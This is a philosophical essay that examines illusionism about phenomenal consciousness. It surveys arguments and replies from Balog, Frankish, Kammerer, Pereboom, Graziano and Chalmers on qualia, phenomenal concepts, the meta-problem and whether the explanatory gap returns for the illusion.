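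In 2016 Balog called illusionism extraordinarily implausible, but by 2023 she was arguing that it is false a priori. Her argument starts from her account of phenomenal concepts, on which the concept cannot occur without the experience. Illusionists need the concept to occur without the experience. She asks them to state their view in the first person, where q is an experience such as a present feeling of anger: "I am aware of q but q doesn't exist."

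Illusionists would not put it like that, since nobody can be aware of something that does not exist. Balog therefore considers a more charitable version, "I am aware of what appears to be q but q doesn't exist", and argues against it roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who makes this judgement forms the concept "what appears to be q" through introspective awareness of something that appears to be q.
2. So an experience that appears to be q exists.
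3. Appearance and reality are the same thing in the case of experience.
4. So q exists, and the judgement is false.

Balog considers this a special case of Descartes's *Cogito*, the argument that he could not be deceived about the fact that he was thinking. When she reflects on her thought that new intelligent species might come into being, her awareness partly consists of that thought. She therefore cannot be wrong that she is having it, or suppose that she is really thinking about maple syrup. She holds that she knows in the same way that what she feels is anger and not languor. This knowledge is a priori only in a loose sense, because she has to have the experience, but she thinks no further evidence, even about the brain, could overturn it.

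The illusionist's claim does not sound contradictory when we state it in terms of neural functions and representations. Balog grants this but thinks one contradictory formulation is enough. "Water is not H2O" is not a priori false, but it expresses the same proposition as "water is not water", which is a priori false.

Illusionists deny Balog's third premise. Without it, the argument shows only that some state exists that the person takes to be q. Chalmers's zombie twin could go through the same steps about pain\*, the brain state the twin calls "pain". On Balog's account, the twin would be right that pain\* exists, but he would not have shown that it feels like anything. Balog can reply that we are acquainted with our pains and the twin is not acquainted with his, but illusionists deny that too.

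She also warns that doubts about introspection could extend to thought. If people could not be sure what they were thinking, they could not rely on any argument, including one for illusionism. But an illusionist does not have to doubt introspection that broadly. Frankish accepts that people can recognise by introspection when they are in pain or sad, and denies only that these states have phenomenal properties. People can reliably tell which state they are in and still be wrong about what kind of property it has.

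### Nida-Rümelin on unmediated awareness

Martine Nida-Rümelin also thinks illusionism is necessarily false. According to Frankish, she concedes that consciousness does not fit the standard scientific picture of the world, and that theoretical considerations would favour illusionism if it were a possible view. Her case therefore depends entirely on showing that it is impossible.

Nida-Rümelin thinks it is confused to talk about experiences having phenomenal properties. On her view, people have the relevant properties, such as feeling sad, which she calls experiential. She explains what she means by pointing to examples and then to the feature they have in common, using descriptions only as aids. She argues that illusionists must either deny that there is any such feature or say that nobody ever has these properties, which would mean that nobody ever feels sad.

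Frankish takes a third option. He grants that the examples share a feature, but suggests it is the property of having certain introspective states and dispositions, which create the illusion of being acquainted with an intrinsic quality. Nida-Rümelin certainly does not mean this, but if only her examples, and not her descriptions, determine what she is referring to, it is hard to see how she can rule it out.

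Her other argument is that if having an experiential property is the same thing as being aware of having it, then nobody can be aware of feeling sad without feeling sad. There would be no separate step of introspection at which a mistake could occur.

This follows, so an illusionist has to deny that the two are the same. Frankish does not see how physical properties could reveal themselves in this way to a physical system. As a physicalist, he concludes that the sense of direct acquaintance is itself an illusion. He does not expect to convince Nida-Rümelin, who is not a physicalist, and says they are "close to bedrock".

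His answer explains what a physicalist should say, but it gives no independent reason to doubt qualia. If he doubts them because he is confident of physicalism, he cannot also use this doubt to decide whether to give up physicalism or qualia, because that would be Leo's double counting. He needs evidence about introspection that would count even for someone with no opinion about physicalism.

### Whether experience can differ from how it appears

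In *The Realist Dilemma*, Beghetto (2023) examines the assumption behind Balog's third premise. Realists often hold that the appearance and the reality of phenomenal properties are indistinguishable, a thesis Beghetto calls No-Gap. John Searle wrote that for consciousness "the existence of the appearance is the reality". Giovanni Merlo and Matt Duncan have recently used No-Gap to argue against illusionism.

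Beghetto argues that "appear" is ambiguous. "Red appears to someone" might mean that there is something it is like for him to see red, which she calls phenomenal appearance. Or it might mean only that he is disposed to judge that something red is there, which she calls epistemic appearance. Illusionists hold that there is no phenomenal appearance, but that people are disposed to judge that there is, which Beghetto puts by saying that red "e-appears to ph-appear".

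If No-Gap is about phenomenal appearance, an illusionist can accept it, because it leaves open whether anything appears that way. If it is about epistemic appearance, it conflicts with illusionism but is no longer obvious, since people can be disposed to make false judgements. Balog's argument works only if one reading is both obvious and incompatible with illusionism.

If we give up No-Gap, introspection could be a causal process that detects states existing independently of it, and any such process can go wrong. Derk Pereboom compares introspection with colour vision, which arguably represents objects as having qualities that resemble our sensations, though the objects lack them. Balog would reject the comparison, because on her view a phenomenal concept contains the experience rather than detecting it as something separate. But her view is a theory about how phenomenal concepts work, and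 introspection alone does not establish it.

Beghetto also considers Anna Giustina's view that a primitive form of introspection gives us infallible knowledge by acquaintance. Beghetto argues that this infallibility is either compatible with the coherence of illusionism or so demanding that primitive introspection doesn't provide it.

If Beghetto is right, our starting credence in qualia should be below 1, but that doesn't justify a figure as low as Leo's 0.6. Beghetto says that once illusionism is viable, its defenders can treat it as the default and leave realists to refute it. This asks too much of realists. Showing that they could be mistaken does not show that they are likely to be, and Ruth, who gives qualia 0.99, already allows for the possibility.

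Frankish cites experiments on change blindness, which suggest that we regularly overestimate how stable and detailed our visual experience is. He infers that we can be under a kind of illusion about our own phenomenal consciousness. However, overestimating how much experience we have is a different mistake from thinking we have it when we have none. Similarly, someone who overestimates the number of coins in her pocket is usually right that there are some.

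Ross (2016) argues in *Illusionism and the Epistemological Problems Facing Phenomenal Realism* that realists cannot claim infallibility at all. If phenomenal properties are real, the facts about them do not depend on anyone's beliefs, so a person must be able to be wrong about her present experience even when she attends to it carefully. But it is hard to describe a convincing example. In Chalmers's example, Nancy attends to what she takes to be a uniform red patch in her visual field and fails to notice that its left and right sides differ in shade. Ross asks what makes it true that her *experience* has two shades. The shades of the object in front of her do not determine this, and the experience seems uniform to her. The example also relies on Nancy not attending carefully.

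This is awkward for realists, but it is questionable whether they must allow for such mistakes. Someone who believes that she has at least one belief cannot be wrong, because holding that belief makes it true. It is still an objective fact that she has a belief. Balog's account works similarly, because a thought that contains anger can occur only if there is anger.

More recently, some philosophers have argued that the concept of phenomenal consciousness is itself the problem. Shabasson (2024), in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, starts from the common realist view that phenomenal consciousness has two components, an experience that is like something for the subject and the subject's knowledge of what it is like. He argues that four realist accounts of phenomenal consciousness are each incoherent. If there are no other accounts, the starting probability that qualia exist should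 be 0. But a realist can dispute that these are the only accounts, and she can also respond to the incoherence by looking for a better description of experience rather than deny that experience exists.

Many realists will say that they do not need certainty. Chalmers argues against illusionism that it is more obvious that people feel pain than that any argument for illusionism is sound. This is a "Moorean" argument, named after G. E. Moore, who thought he was more certain that he had hands than of any premise in an argument for scepticism. *How can you be so sure?* (2022) objects that defenders of Chalmers's argument cannot show that its crucial premise has the kind of support they need. Illusionists can add that they also expect qualia to *seem* obvious, so this appearance is not much evidence either way. A realist will answer that her evidence is the pain, not how obvious it seems. She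 and the illusionist disagree about whether she has that evidence, so neither can use this point to persuade the other. But if she finds nothing wrong with her judgement that she is in pain, she can reasonably remain very confident in it.

### Causal closure and the case for physicalism

Most of the case for physicalism depends on causal closure. Balog says that closure became mainstream among philosophers and scientists, especially in the twentieth century, and that with it came the view that all human behaviour has a purely physical explanation. The usual argument from closure to physicalism about pain is:

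1. Every physical event has a sufficient physical cause.
2. Pains cause physical events, such as someone pulling a hand away from a flame.
3. These events do not have two separate sufficient causes.
4. Therefore, pains are physical.

The conclusion is hard to avoid without accepting some drawback. Interactionists deny the first premise and have to expect gaps in the physical explanation of behaviour. Epiphenomenalists deny the second, so they have to accept that pain plays no part in causing behaviour, even when a dualist writes a book about pain. Dualists who believe that behaviour has two sufficient causes deny the third.

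Even so, the argument supports illusionism less than it may seem to, because its second premise assumes that there are pains. If "pain" means a felt quality, the argument supports conservative realism. If it means a state with a certain causal role, a dualist can accept the conclusion and say that the felt quality is something else. Illusionists can still use closure to argue that we don't need non-physical qualities to explain anything people do or say. If so, the only evidence for such qualities comes from introspection.

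Russellian monists can accept closure too, so someone could be nearly certain of closure and much less certain of physicalism as Balog defines it. This helps Balog's third premise, because one can give up physicalism without giving up the best evidence for it. In *Disillusioned*, Balog grants that the panpsychist alternative may provide the most intelligible picture of how mind and brain are related, but she objects that it cannot explain how experiences combine.

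### The meta-problem and the debunking argument

Closure also raises doubts about our reasons for believing in qualia. If physical causes are enough to explain everything people say about consciousness, perhaps people would say the same things whether or not they were conscious.

In 2018 Chalmers proposed a research programme on what he calls the meta-problem of consciousness, which is to explain why people think that consciousness is a problem. He wanted both realists and illusionists to be able to work on it, so he asked for explanations in topic-neutral terms, without words such as "conscious" or "phenomenal". The beliefs to explain would include "We have special properties that are hard to explain" and "We have properties that robots might lack". He also discussed, without endorsing it, an argument that such an explanation would undermine belief in consciousness. Balog presents it like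 this, in slightly different words:

1. What we believe about consciousness has a correct explanation that does not involve consciousness itself.
2. If there is such an explanation, those beliefs have no justification.
3. Therefore, our beliefs about consciousness have no justification.

This debunking argument does not use the explicability principle, so an illusionist could use it even if Balog is right that the principle is false. But it shows at most that we have no good reason to believe in consciousness, not that consciousness is unreal. It also relies on an explanation that nobody has yet produced.

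Balog argues that a topic-neutral explanation of the beliefs will not work. Suppose someone hates bright red carnations but likes all others. When he receives a bright red one, he thinks, "I don't want this carnation in my house." His thought does not mention colour, but an explanation of it that left out the flower's redness would wrongly predict the same reaction to a pink one. Likewise, an explanation of why people find consciousness puzzling must not predict that they will be equally puzzled by thoughts or the yogis' flurgs. Balog thinks that only acquaintance accounts for this difference, and that acquaintance has no topic-neutral description.

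Balog considers the suggestion that we could instead describe the beliefs as brain processes, which surely have a neural explanation. She accepts that they have one, but responds differently in two papers. In *Disillusioned*, she rejects the second premise on this reading, because beliefs that have a physical explanation can still be justified. In the 2023 paper, she objects to the first premise instead. If consciousness is physical, a complete neural explanation of the beliefs can be expected to mention it under another description, so the explanation is not independent of consciousness.

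Her claim about topic-neutral explanations is the weaker part of her argument. A yogi who thinks about his flurg and a person who thinks about her pain say different things, so by closure there must be a physical difference between them. An illusionist can try to describe this difference in functional terms. Frankish suspects that phenomenal concepts have more structure than they seem to, including an emotional component. He mentions people with pain asymbolia, who recognise their pains but do not find them distressing, and asks whether they have the same concept of pain as the rest of us. Balog gives good reasons to think that one kind of topic-neutral account is not enough, but she does not show that every such account would fail. A successful account would have to explain why people judge that they are acquainted with something, but it would not have to define acquaintance.

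The 2023 reply is better, but only someone who thinks qualia are physical can use it. If qualia are non-physical and closure is true, a complete physical explanation of what people believe about qualia does not mention them under any description. Chalmers calls a related difficulty the coincidence problem. On most non-physicalist views, the processes that make people say they are conscious could have occurred without consciousness, or with pleasure in place of pain, so it seems to be luck that what they say is true. Balog thinks the strongest arguments against dualism are based on this problem and on mental causation.

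These difficulties affect the part of her dilemma on which the explicability principle is true. There she advises us to keep qualia and give up physicalism. But she then has to give up her own answer to the debunking argument too, because it assumes that qualia are physical even though nobody can explain them perspicuously in physical terms, and the principle rules that out. An epiphenomenalist who follows her advice ends up believing in qualia that have no influence on that belief. Interactionists and Russellian monists are better placed, since on their views feelings help to cause what people say about them. So if the principle is true, whether Ruth can keep her 0.99 for qualia depends largely on which of these views she adopts in place of physicalism.

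Progress on the meta-problem may not settle the matter. White argues in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier* that every main position on consciousness can offer some explanation of why people report a problem, and that we cannot tell which is correct without already assuming one of the positions.

### The charge of scientism

Balog also thinks illusionism is attractive for a bad reason. She accuses Frankish of scientism, which she defines as the view that science is the best way to study everything, though she admits that this charge goes beyond what he explicitly argues. She imagines a super-intelligent creature that has no feelings but knows everything about people that can be learned from biology and neuroscience. She says it would know nothing about value or meaning. In her 2023 paper, she adds that believing in illusionism could make people care less about one another.

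Frankish denies the charge. He relies on science to explain consciousness because, as with anything else in nature, he wants an account that human interests and biases distort as little as possible. He says this does not devalue the humanities, the arts or spiritual traditions, which may capture things that science cannot easily express. He also points out, following Jay Garfield, that the Buddhist philosopher Vasubandhu held similar views long before modern science.

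Vasubandhu reached such a view without worshipping science, but present-day illusionists may not have. People's motives for holding a view do not make it false, and neither do its consequences. Balog agrees about the consequences, saying that if illusionism were true, we would have to accept both it and the loss of what we took to be our moral concerns.

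## Whether the explanatory gap returns for the illusion

Suppose that illusionism is true and Tom has just stepped off the fairground ride. His giddiness has no felt quality, but it seems to him to have one. That it seems this way is itself a truth. If every truth is perspicuously explicable from the fundamental truths, then this one is too, and a physicalist has to find the explanation in physics. The four claims that cannot all be true therefore have a counterpart:

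1. Truths about how experiences seem are not perspicuously explicable from physical truths.
2. Every truth is perspicuously explicable from the fundamental truths about the world.
3. The fundamental truths are all physical.
4. There are truths about how experiences seem.

Illusionists avoided the original conflict by denying that there are phenomenal truths, but they can't avoid this one by denying (4), because they hold that experiences seem to have phenomenal properties. They could say that experiences only seem to seem to have them, but the same question would arise about the further seeming. If they keep the explicability principle and physicalism, they have to show that (1) is false.

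Balog does not put her objections in this form, and Frankish probably does not hold the principle as strictly as she thinks. But he still needs to explain the illusion, because he recommends illusionism to physicalists who are unwilling to live with an explanatory gap, and it would offer them little if the illusion were as inexplicable as real consciousness.

### What would solve the illusion problem

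To solve the illusion problem as Frankish defines it, illusionists have to explain what makes experiences seem to have phenomenal properties and why this illusion has such a strong hold on people. Explaining the illusion by real phenomenal properties of introspective states would be self-defeating, so illusionists have to describe in broadly functional terms what these states represent. They also have to explain why phenomenal consciousness seems so vivid, and why someone who accepts illusionism is still strongly disposed to judge that her experiences have phenomenal properties.

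Frankish answers the objection that an illusion needs a conscious audience by arguing that the audience is the whole person, not an observer inside the head. Once the brain has produced an introspective representation, many unintelligent subsystems can react to it, as they do to representations of the outside world.

A perspicuous explanation of the illusion would resemble the explanation of boiling water:

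1. P describes everything that happens in Tom's brain.
2. A perfect reasoner works out that Tom's brain monitors his giddiness and represents it in a simplified way, and that this makes him say that no physical description could capture it.
3. Anyone who has the concept of seeming can recognise this as a description of a state that seems to Tom to have a felt quality.

The derivation failed at step 3 for pain. Whether it also fails for the illusion depends on what "seems" means and on whether physical facts can make Tom's representation about a felt quality rather than something else.

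### How a concept could be about qualia that nobody has

People often think about things that do not exist. They can build the concept of a unicorn from the concepts of a horse and a horn. In the case of ghosts, or of phlogiston (a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off), we can explain which appearances misled people. Balog thinks phenomenal concepts are too simple and direct for anyone to have built them from other concepts. In her 2023 paper, Balog adds that we cannot explain them by misleading appearances either, since a phenomenal concept is itself the concept of an appearance. She presents illusionists with a dilemma:

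1. Phenomenal concepts either refer to properties that nothing has or refer to no properties at all.
2. If they refer to properties that nothing has, it is a miracle that people grasp these properties so directly.
3. If they refer to no properties at all, they are meaningless, or "mental junk".
4. So illusionism either requires a miracle or makes our introspective thoughts meaningless.

Balog suspects that illusionism seems plausible to readers only because they are acquainted with qualia. They know what illusionists are talking about, so they do not ask how creatures without qualia could know this.

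Levine's point about richness makes the problem harder. A woman looking at a paint chart may see dozens of reds she cannot name, and each seems to have its own definite quality. Levine questions whether anyone could explain such rich and determinate representations without appealing to actual phenomenal properties. He suggests that when we think about what an experience is like, the thought includes the phenomenal property itself, much as in Balog's account.

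### Functional roles and hidden structure

According to some theories, a concept gets its content from causal connections with the thing it refers to. Frankish concedes that illusionism is hard to reconcile with strong versions of these theories, because a property that nothing has cannot cause anyone to think about it. He prefers functional-role semantics, on which a concept's content depends on its role in a person's thinking. For example, someone understands the word "and" if she is willing to infer "it is raining" from "it is raining and it is cold", and to make a few similar inferences, even though the word doesn't refer to any object. The role of a phenomenal concept would include its links to other concepts, sensory representations, associations and behaviour.

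A concept can get its content from its functional role without being a concept *of* that role. "And", for example, gets its meaning from its role in inference but is not about inference. So Frankish can adopt functional-role semantics and still deny, against analytic functionalists, that the concept of pain has a functional definition.

Balog calls this suggestion "little more than hand-waving". Frankish accepts the description, but says that he is at least waving towards a coherent research programme. Balog's complaint is fair, because nobody has yet specified a role that would make a concept be about phenomenal redness and not just a colour or a brain state.

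Frankish makes a more specific suggestion, that phenomenal concepts are hybrids. People may have a general concept of a phenomenal property as a simple, intrinsic and immediately known property of experience. This concept might be innate, or come from their own theorising or their culture. They can also recognise various sensory states when these occur. The concept of a shade of phenomenal red could then be the concept of *this* kind of phenomenal property, where "this" depends on the ability to recognise a certain sensory state. Frankish compares this to a gullible person at a séance thinking about "that kind of ectoplasm".

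If this is right, phenomenal concepts have parts, and having them is not miraculous. The proposal also partly answers Levine. If the woman's visual system can distinguish a hundred reds, she can think of each one as the phenomenal property that goes with a particular sensory state. The variety then comes from the sensory states, which everyone agrees she has.

A realist will say that the description "simple, intrinsic and immediately known" leaves out the redness, because it fits phenomenal green just as well. Illusionists can distinguish the two by their sensory states, but they do not think those states have any felt quality. They can reply that we only think we have a definite quality in mind. This reply is consistent, but it means that we are also mistaken about how specific our concepts are, and illusionists must explain that mistake too.

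Frankish doubts that realists can explain phenomenal content any better, since a thought can contain something without representing it. Following Georges Rey, he argues that even if a thought contained a feel, some mechanism would still have to detect its features and represent them to the rest of the mind. Illusionists could use the same account of how the mechanism represents these features without positing the feel. Balog can say that we are acquainted with the feel, but Frankish replies that acquaintance is unexplained too. He is right that realists also lack a theory of phenomenal content, but this does not give illusionists one.

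### Impossible objects

Balog's charge of meaninglessness is weaker. The concept of the largest prime number refers to nothing that could exist, but it is meaningful, since otherwise nobody could prove that there is no such number. Frankish suspects that phenomenal concepts are inconsistent too. He grants that if they are, they presumably do not pick out any property, not even one that nothing has. But he denies that this makes them junk, since they may still express how we relate to stimuli and help us keep track of our own sensory states.

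He illustrates this with the Penrose triangle, a drawing of three solid bars that seem to join at right angles to form a triangle, an arrangement that is impossible in three-dimensional space. The psychologist Richard Gregory made an ungainly open structure that looks like a solid Penrose triangle from exactly one angle. Nicholas Humphrey calls it the Gregundrum and compares it to the brain state behind a sensation. People who see a Gregundrum from the right angle visually represent it as an impossible object. This representation is radically mistaken, but it may be the best way to pick out Gregundra, which have little in common except that they produce the illusion. Phenomenal concepts might similarly pick out messy physical properties by misrepresenting them.

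This shows that a representation can be useful and meaningful even if nothing could match it, but it does not show how people came to represent felt qualities in particular. Someone who sees a Penrose triangle represents edges, corners and angles, which all exist elsewhere, and only their combination is impossible. Balog thinks a phenomenal concept has no such parts, so the comparison with the triangle helps only if Frankish is right that it has them.

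### Why the illusion is so hard to imagine

Even with a good theory of phenomenal concepts, illusionism might remain very hard to believe. People who measure the lines in the Müller-Lyer figure soon accept that the lines are equal, though they still look unequal. In *Can you believe it?*, François Kammerer argues that illusionists have to explain why their view is so much harder to accept than that the lines are equal. He calls this the illusion meta-problem, and earlier called it the hardest aspect of the illusion problem.

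In *The illusion of conscious experience*, Kammerer says that he has trouble imagining that he seems, introspectively, to be experiencing red when he is not. Extreme confidence alone does not explain this, since he says he is also extremely confident of having two hands but has no trouble imagining that he is hallucinating them.

Suppose some students blindfold a new member of their fraternity, tell him that a razor is about to cut his throat, and touch him with an icicle. He judges that he is in pain before he realises that he only feels cold. We can easily understand this as a hasty judgement. It is much harder to imagine that everything appeared to him as if he were in pain, but he was never in pain. Since we can understand the hasty judgement, this difficulty is not just that people cannot make mistakes about their experiences.

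### Kammerer's solution

Kammerer proposes that introspection depends on an innate theory of the mind that works automatically and that people cannot change by reflection. They may not be able to state the theory, but it governs how they think about experiences. Its core consists of four principles:

- **Appearance:** things can appear to a person, either correctly or incorrectly.
- **Receptive affection:** they appear to her because something affects her inwardly, and these inner affections are experiences.
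- **Resemblance:** a thing appears to her if and only if, of all the inner affections she could have, she has the one that most resembles it.
- **Individuation:** an experience of a thing is an affection that makes that thing appear to her.

Kammerer does not think the theory is true. He thinks that nothing in us makes things appear by resembling them. But he argues that anyone who thinks in this way will find illusionism incoherent:

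1. If a red rose appears to Julie, she has the affection that most resembles the presence of a red rose. She could have it when there is no rose, so it makes sense that she might be under an illusion.
2. Now suppose it appears to Julie that she is having an experience of a red rose. Then she has the affection that most resembles an experience of a red rose.
3. An experience of a red rose is itself an affection, and nothing resembles it as much as it resembles itself.
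4. So Julie is having an experience of a red rose, and it cannot falsely appear to her that she is.

Illusionism will therefore seem contradictory even if it is true. People need a different concept of appearance to state it coherently. Kammerer suggests a functional concept, a form of epistemic appearance. In this sense, something appears to a person to be so if she is momentarily disposed to believe it and her other beliefs cannot remove that disposition.

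The proposal also helps illusionists meet Balog's demand that they explain why awareness of an experience seems to contain the experience. If Kammerer is right, it seems that way because people think of the experience and its appearance as a single affection.

He offers no direct evidence for the theory and aims only to show how the illusion could be possible. The idea that experiences resemble their objects does go back at least to Aristotle and Epicurus, which is some reason to think it comes naturally. But a realist could accept that people think about experiences in this way and add that these people are right that experiences cannot merely appear to exist. The four principles also do not mention how experiences feel. They better explain why people think that an experience could not be an illusion than why people think that it has a felt quality. In *House of Mirrors*, Kammerer uses a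 new framework that he calls Meta-Cartesianism to explain why the illusion is unique.

### Pereboom's and Graziano's mechanisms

Other illusionist theories start with introspection. Pereboom uses a comparison with colour vision to illustrate his qualitative inaccuracy hypothesis, the hypothesis that introspection represents experiences as having qualitative natures they lack. He argues that this might be true but does not explicitly endorse it.

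Pereboom also answers the objection that being under the illusion would itself feel like something. He proposes that this feeling is a further illusion, because introspection may misrepresent its own representations in the same way that it misrepresents experiences. This need not lead to an infinite regress because, as Frankish points out, mental states seem to have phenomenal properties only when someone introspects them, and people can introspect only so far. But he finds it puzzling that a representation of an experience should seem to feel like the experience.

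Attention is the brain's selection of some information for deeper processing. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano thinks the brain controls this selection using a simplified model of it, the attention schema. The model leaves out the neurons and signals and represents attention as a kind of direct mental possession of things. Graziano imagines a robot with such a model looking at an apple. The robot would report that its mental possession of the apple was an essence inside itself, with no physical properties.

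Graziano dislikes calling consciousness an illusion, because attention is real and the brain's model of it is useful. But in *Illusionism Big and Small*, Graziano (2024) argues that the brain's models are never fully accurate, so any working theory of something we know by introspection almost certainly needs an element of illusionism. He describes six such theories and argues that even well-known rivals, such as global workspace theory, would be stronger with an illusionist layer.

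| Theory | What people misrepresent | What it explains best | What it leaves most unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereboom's | The qualitative nature of experiences | How the illusion could itself seem to feel like something | How introspection can represent qualities that nothing has |
| Graziano's | The brain's own attention | Why a brain would have a distorted model of itself | Why red and green seem to differ in quality |
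| Kammerer's | Perceptual states, as affections that resemble their objects | Why illusionism seems incoherent | Why these states seem to have felt qualities |

Kammerer argues that neither Pereboom nor Graziano solves the illusion meta-problem. Pereboom suggests that people find his hypothesis less credible than the parallel one about colours because they cannot check introspection with instruments or from another point of view. That might explain why they do not believe it, but not why they can hardly make sense of it. Graziano's theory could explain why the impression of consciousness persists after people learn about attention. But the Müller-Lyer illusion also persists, and nobody finds it hard to understand that the lines are equal.

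The three theories are compatible, at least in outline. The brain might have a simplified model of attention, and people might interpret this model using an innate theory of the mind. This combination would explain more than any one of the theories alone, but it would still not explain how people come to represent felt qualities.

### Whether an illusion is easier to explain

Jesse Prinz suggests that the illusion may be no easier to explain than consciousness, and that the two explanations may need very similar resources. He also argues that an illusion requires something to seem a certain way. If the seeming is a phenomenal state, illusionists have not eliminated phenomenal properties, and if it is a belief, it is too coarse to account for the richness of experience. Frankish replies that beliefs may do more than we imagine, and that the illusion may also depend on sensory or introspective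 representations that are fine-grained but not phenomenal.

Frankish answers the broader claim with a rule from stage magic. The more magical something seems, the easier it usually is to create the illusion of it than the reality. A magician can't saw a woman in half and put her back together, but he can make it look as if he has. If consciousness seems impossible to explain, Frankish argues, we should expect the illusion of it to be easier to explain.

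A representation does not need to have the properties it represents, so a complicated brain state can represent itself as simple. Illusionists therefore do not have to find anything in the brain that really is simple, private and intrinsic.

But the rule is not a good answer to Prinz. He is a reductive realist, so he does not think there is any magic to produce. The rule favours illusionism only over views on which phenomenal properties are as strange as they seem. A magician also has an audience that can already see, and needs only to control what they see, whereas illusionists have to explain how phenomenal properties could seem to exist at all.

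### Chalmers's dilemma applied to the illusion

Chalmers used a dilemma to argue that no account of phenomenal concepts could both have a physical explanation and explain our epistemic situation. We can test illusionism in a similar way. This argument is a construction and does not come from Balog. Let S be the claim that it seems to us that we have qualia, and put S in place of Chalmers's C:

- If P and not S is conceivable, then S is not physically explicable.
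- If P and not S is not conceivable, then S cannot explain our epistemic situation.

The result depends on what "seems" means.

**Seeming as something felt.** S might mean that there is something it is like to be under the illusion. If zombies are conceivable, then P and not S is conceivable too, and the whole explanatory gap returns. Several recent critics read illusionism this way. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) calls the objection a "bootstrapping problem", since being under the impression that one is in pain already seems to be an experiential state. Karak (2024), in *What if We Seem to Seem and Not Seem?*, calls illusionism self-refuting because phenomenal illusions seem to us just as much as phenomenality does.

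These objections would be decisive if illusionists accepted S in this sense, but illusionists deny that there is any phenomenal appearance, so they have none to explain. Kammerer explicitly concludes that we seem to be phenomenally conscious in the functional sense of "seem", but not in the intuitive sense. This claim is stranger than the usual statement of illusionism, which most readers will probably understand in the intuitive sense.

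**Seeming as a functional state.** S might instead mean that people have states with the causal role of a belief in qualia. These states lead people to say that their experiences have felt qualities, to reason accordingly, and to go on doing so even if they accept an argument that there are no such qualities. P and not S is then inconceivable, because a physical duplicate of Tom would have states with the same causes and effects. The illusion in this sense leaves no explanatory gap. Explaining it is an ordinary scientific problem, though perhaps a very hard one.

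Researchers can already work on this problem as part of Chalmers's meta-problem. *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) argues that people invented mime, language and art to make their inner states public, and that the hard problem persists because they have an inflated expectation of being perfectly understood.

Theories of the illusion also have testable consequences. When surgeons cut the main connection between the two halves of a patient's brain, each half shows signs of consciousness in the everyday sense. If consciousness is an introspective illusion, each half must be able to introspect and be subject to the illusion. Nicole Marinsek and Michael Gazzaniga reviewed the experimental evidence and tentatively concluded that both halves meet these conditions.

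But if P and not S is inconceivable, Chalmers's second conditional implies that S cannot explain our epistemic situation. His reason is that zombies would satisfy S but would not know what we know about our experiences. Illusionists think that we are zombies in the technical sense, so they deny that we have this further knowledge. The dilemma therefore threatens them less than it threatens conservative realists, who accept that Mary learns what it is like to see red. This reply will not persuade anyone who thinks that Mary learns this.

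Maung (2024) raises a different problem in *The paradox of phenomenal judgement and the case against illusionism*. Maung argues that if "seems" does not refer to an experience, illusionists show at most that our judgements about consciousness are unjustified, which only restates a difficulty Chalmers had already described. This is right as far as it goes, and the debunking argument also shows at most that these judgements are unjustified.

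**Seeming as representation.** S might also mean that people represent their experiences as having felt qualities. S then covers what people's states are about as well as their causal role. Frankish needs this sense when he says that introspection *misrepresents* experience. Whether P and not S is conceivable now depends on what determines the content of these representations. If functional role does, zombies' representations have the same content as ours, and S follows from P. If only someone who has had felt qualities can have concepts of them, zombies have different concepts, and P leaves out what ours are about.

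The gap is smaller in the sense that every physicalist needs some account of how physical states can be about anything, and many expect one that does not mention phenomenal properties. Illusionists also need to explain how a state can be about a felt quality if there are no felt qualities. The hybrid theory is a start, but Balog's dilemma is still a problem because nobody has shown that a functional role or a combination of ordinary concepts is enough.

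If this part of the problem turned out to be insoluble, illusionists could borrow Balog's strategy and say that the seeming is physical and resists explanation only because of the special concepts we use to think about it. But if this reply works for the fact that Tom seems to feel giddy, it should work equally well for the fact that he feels giddy. A conservative realist could then accept that the giddiness is real, and the gap would be no reason to call it an illusion.
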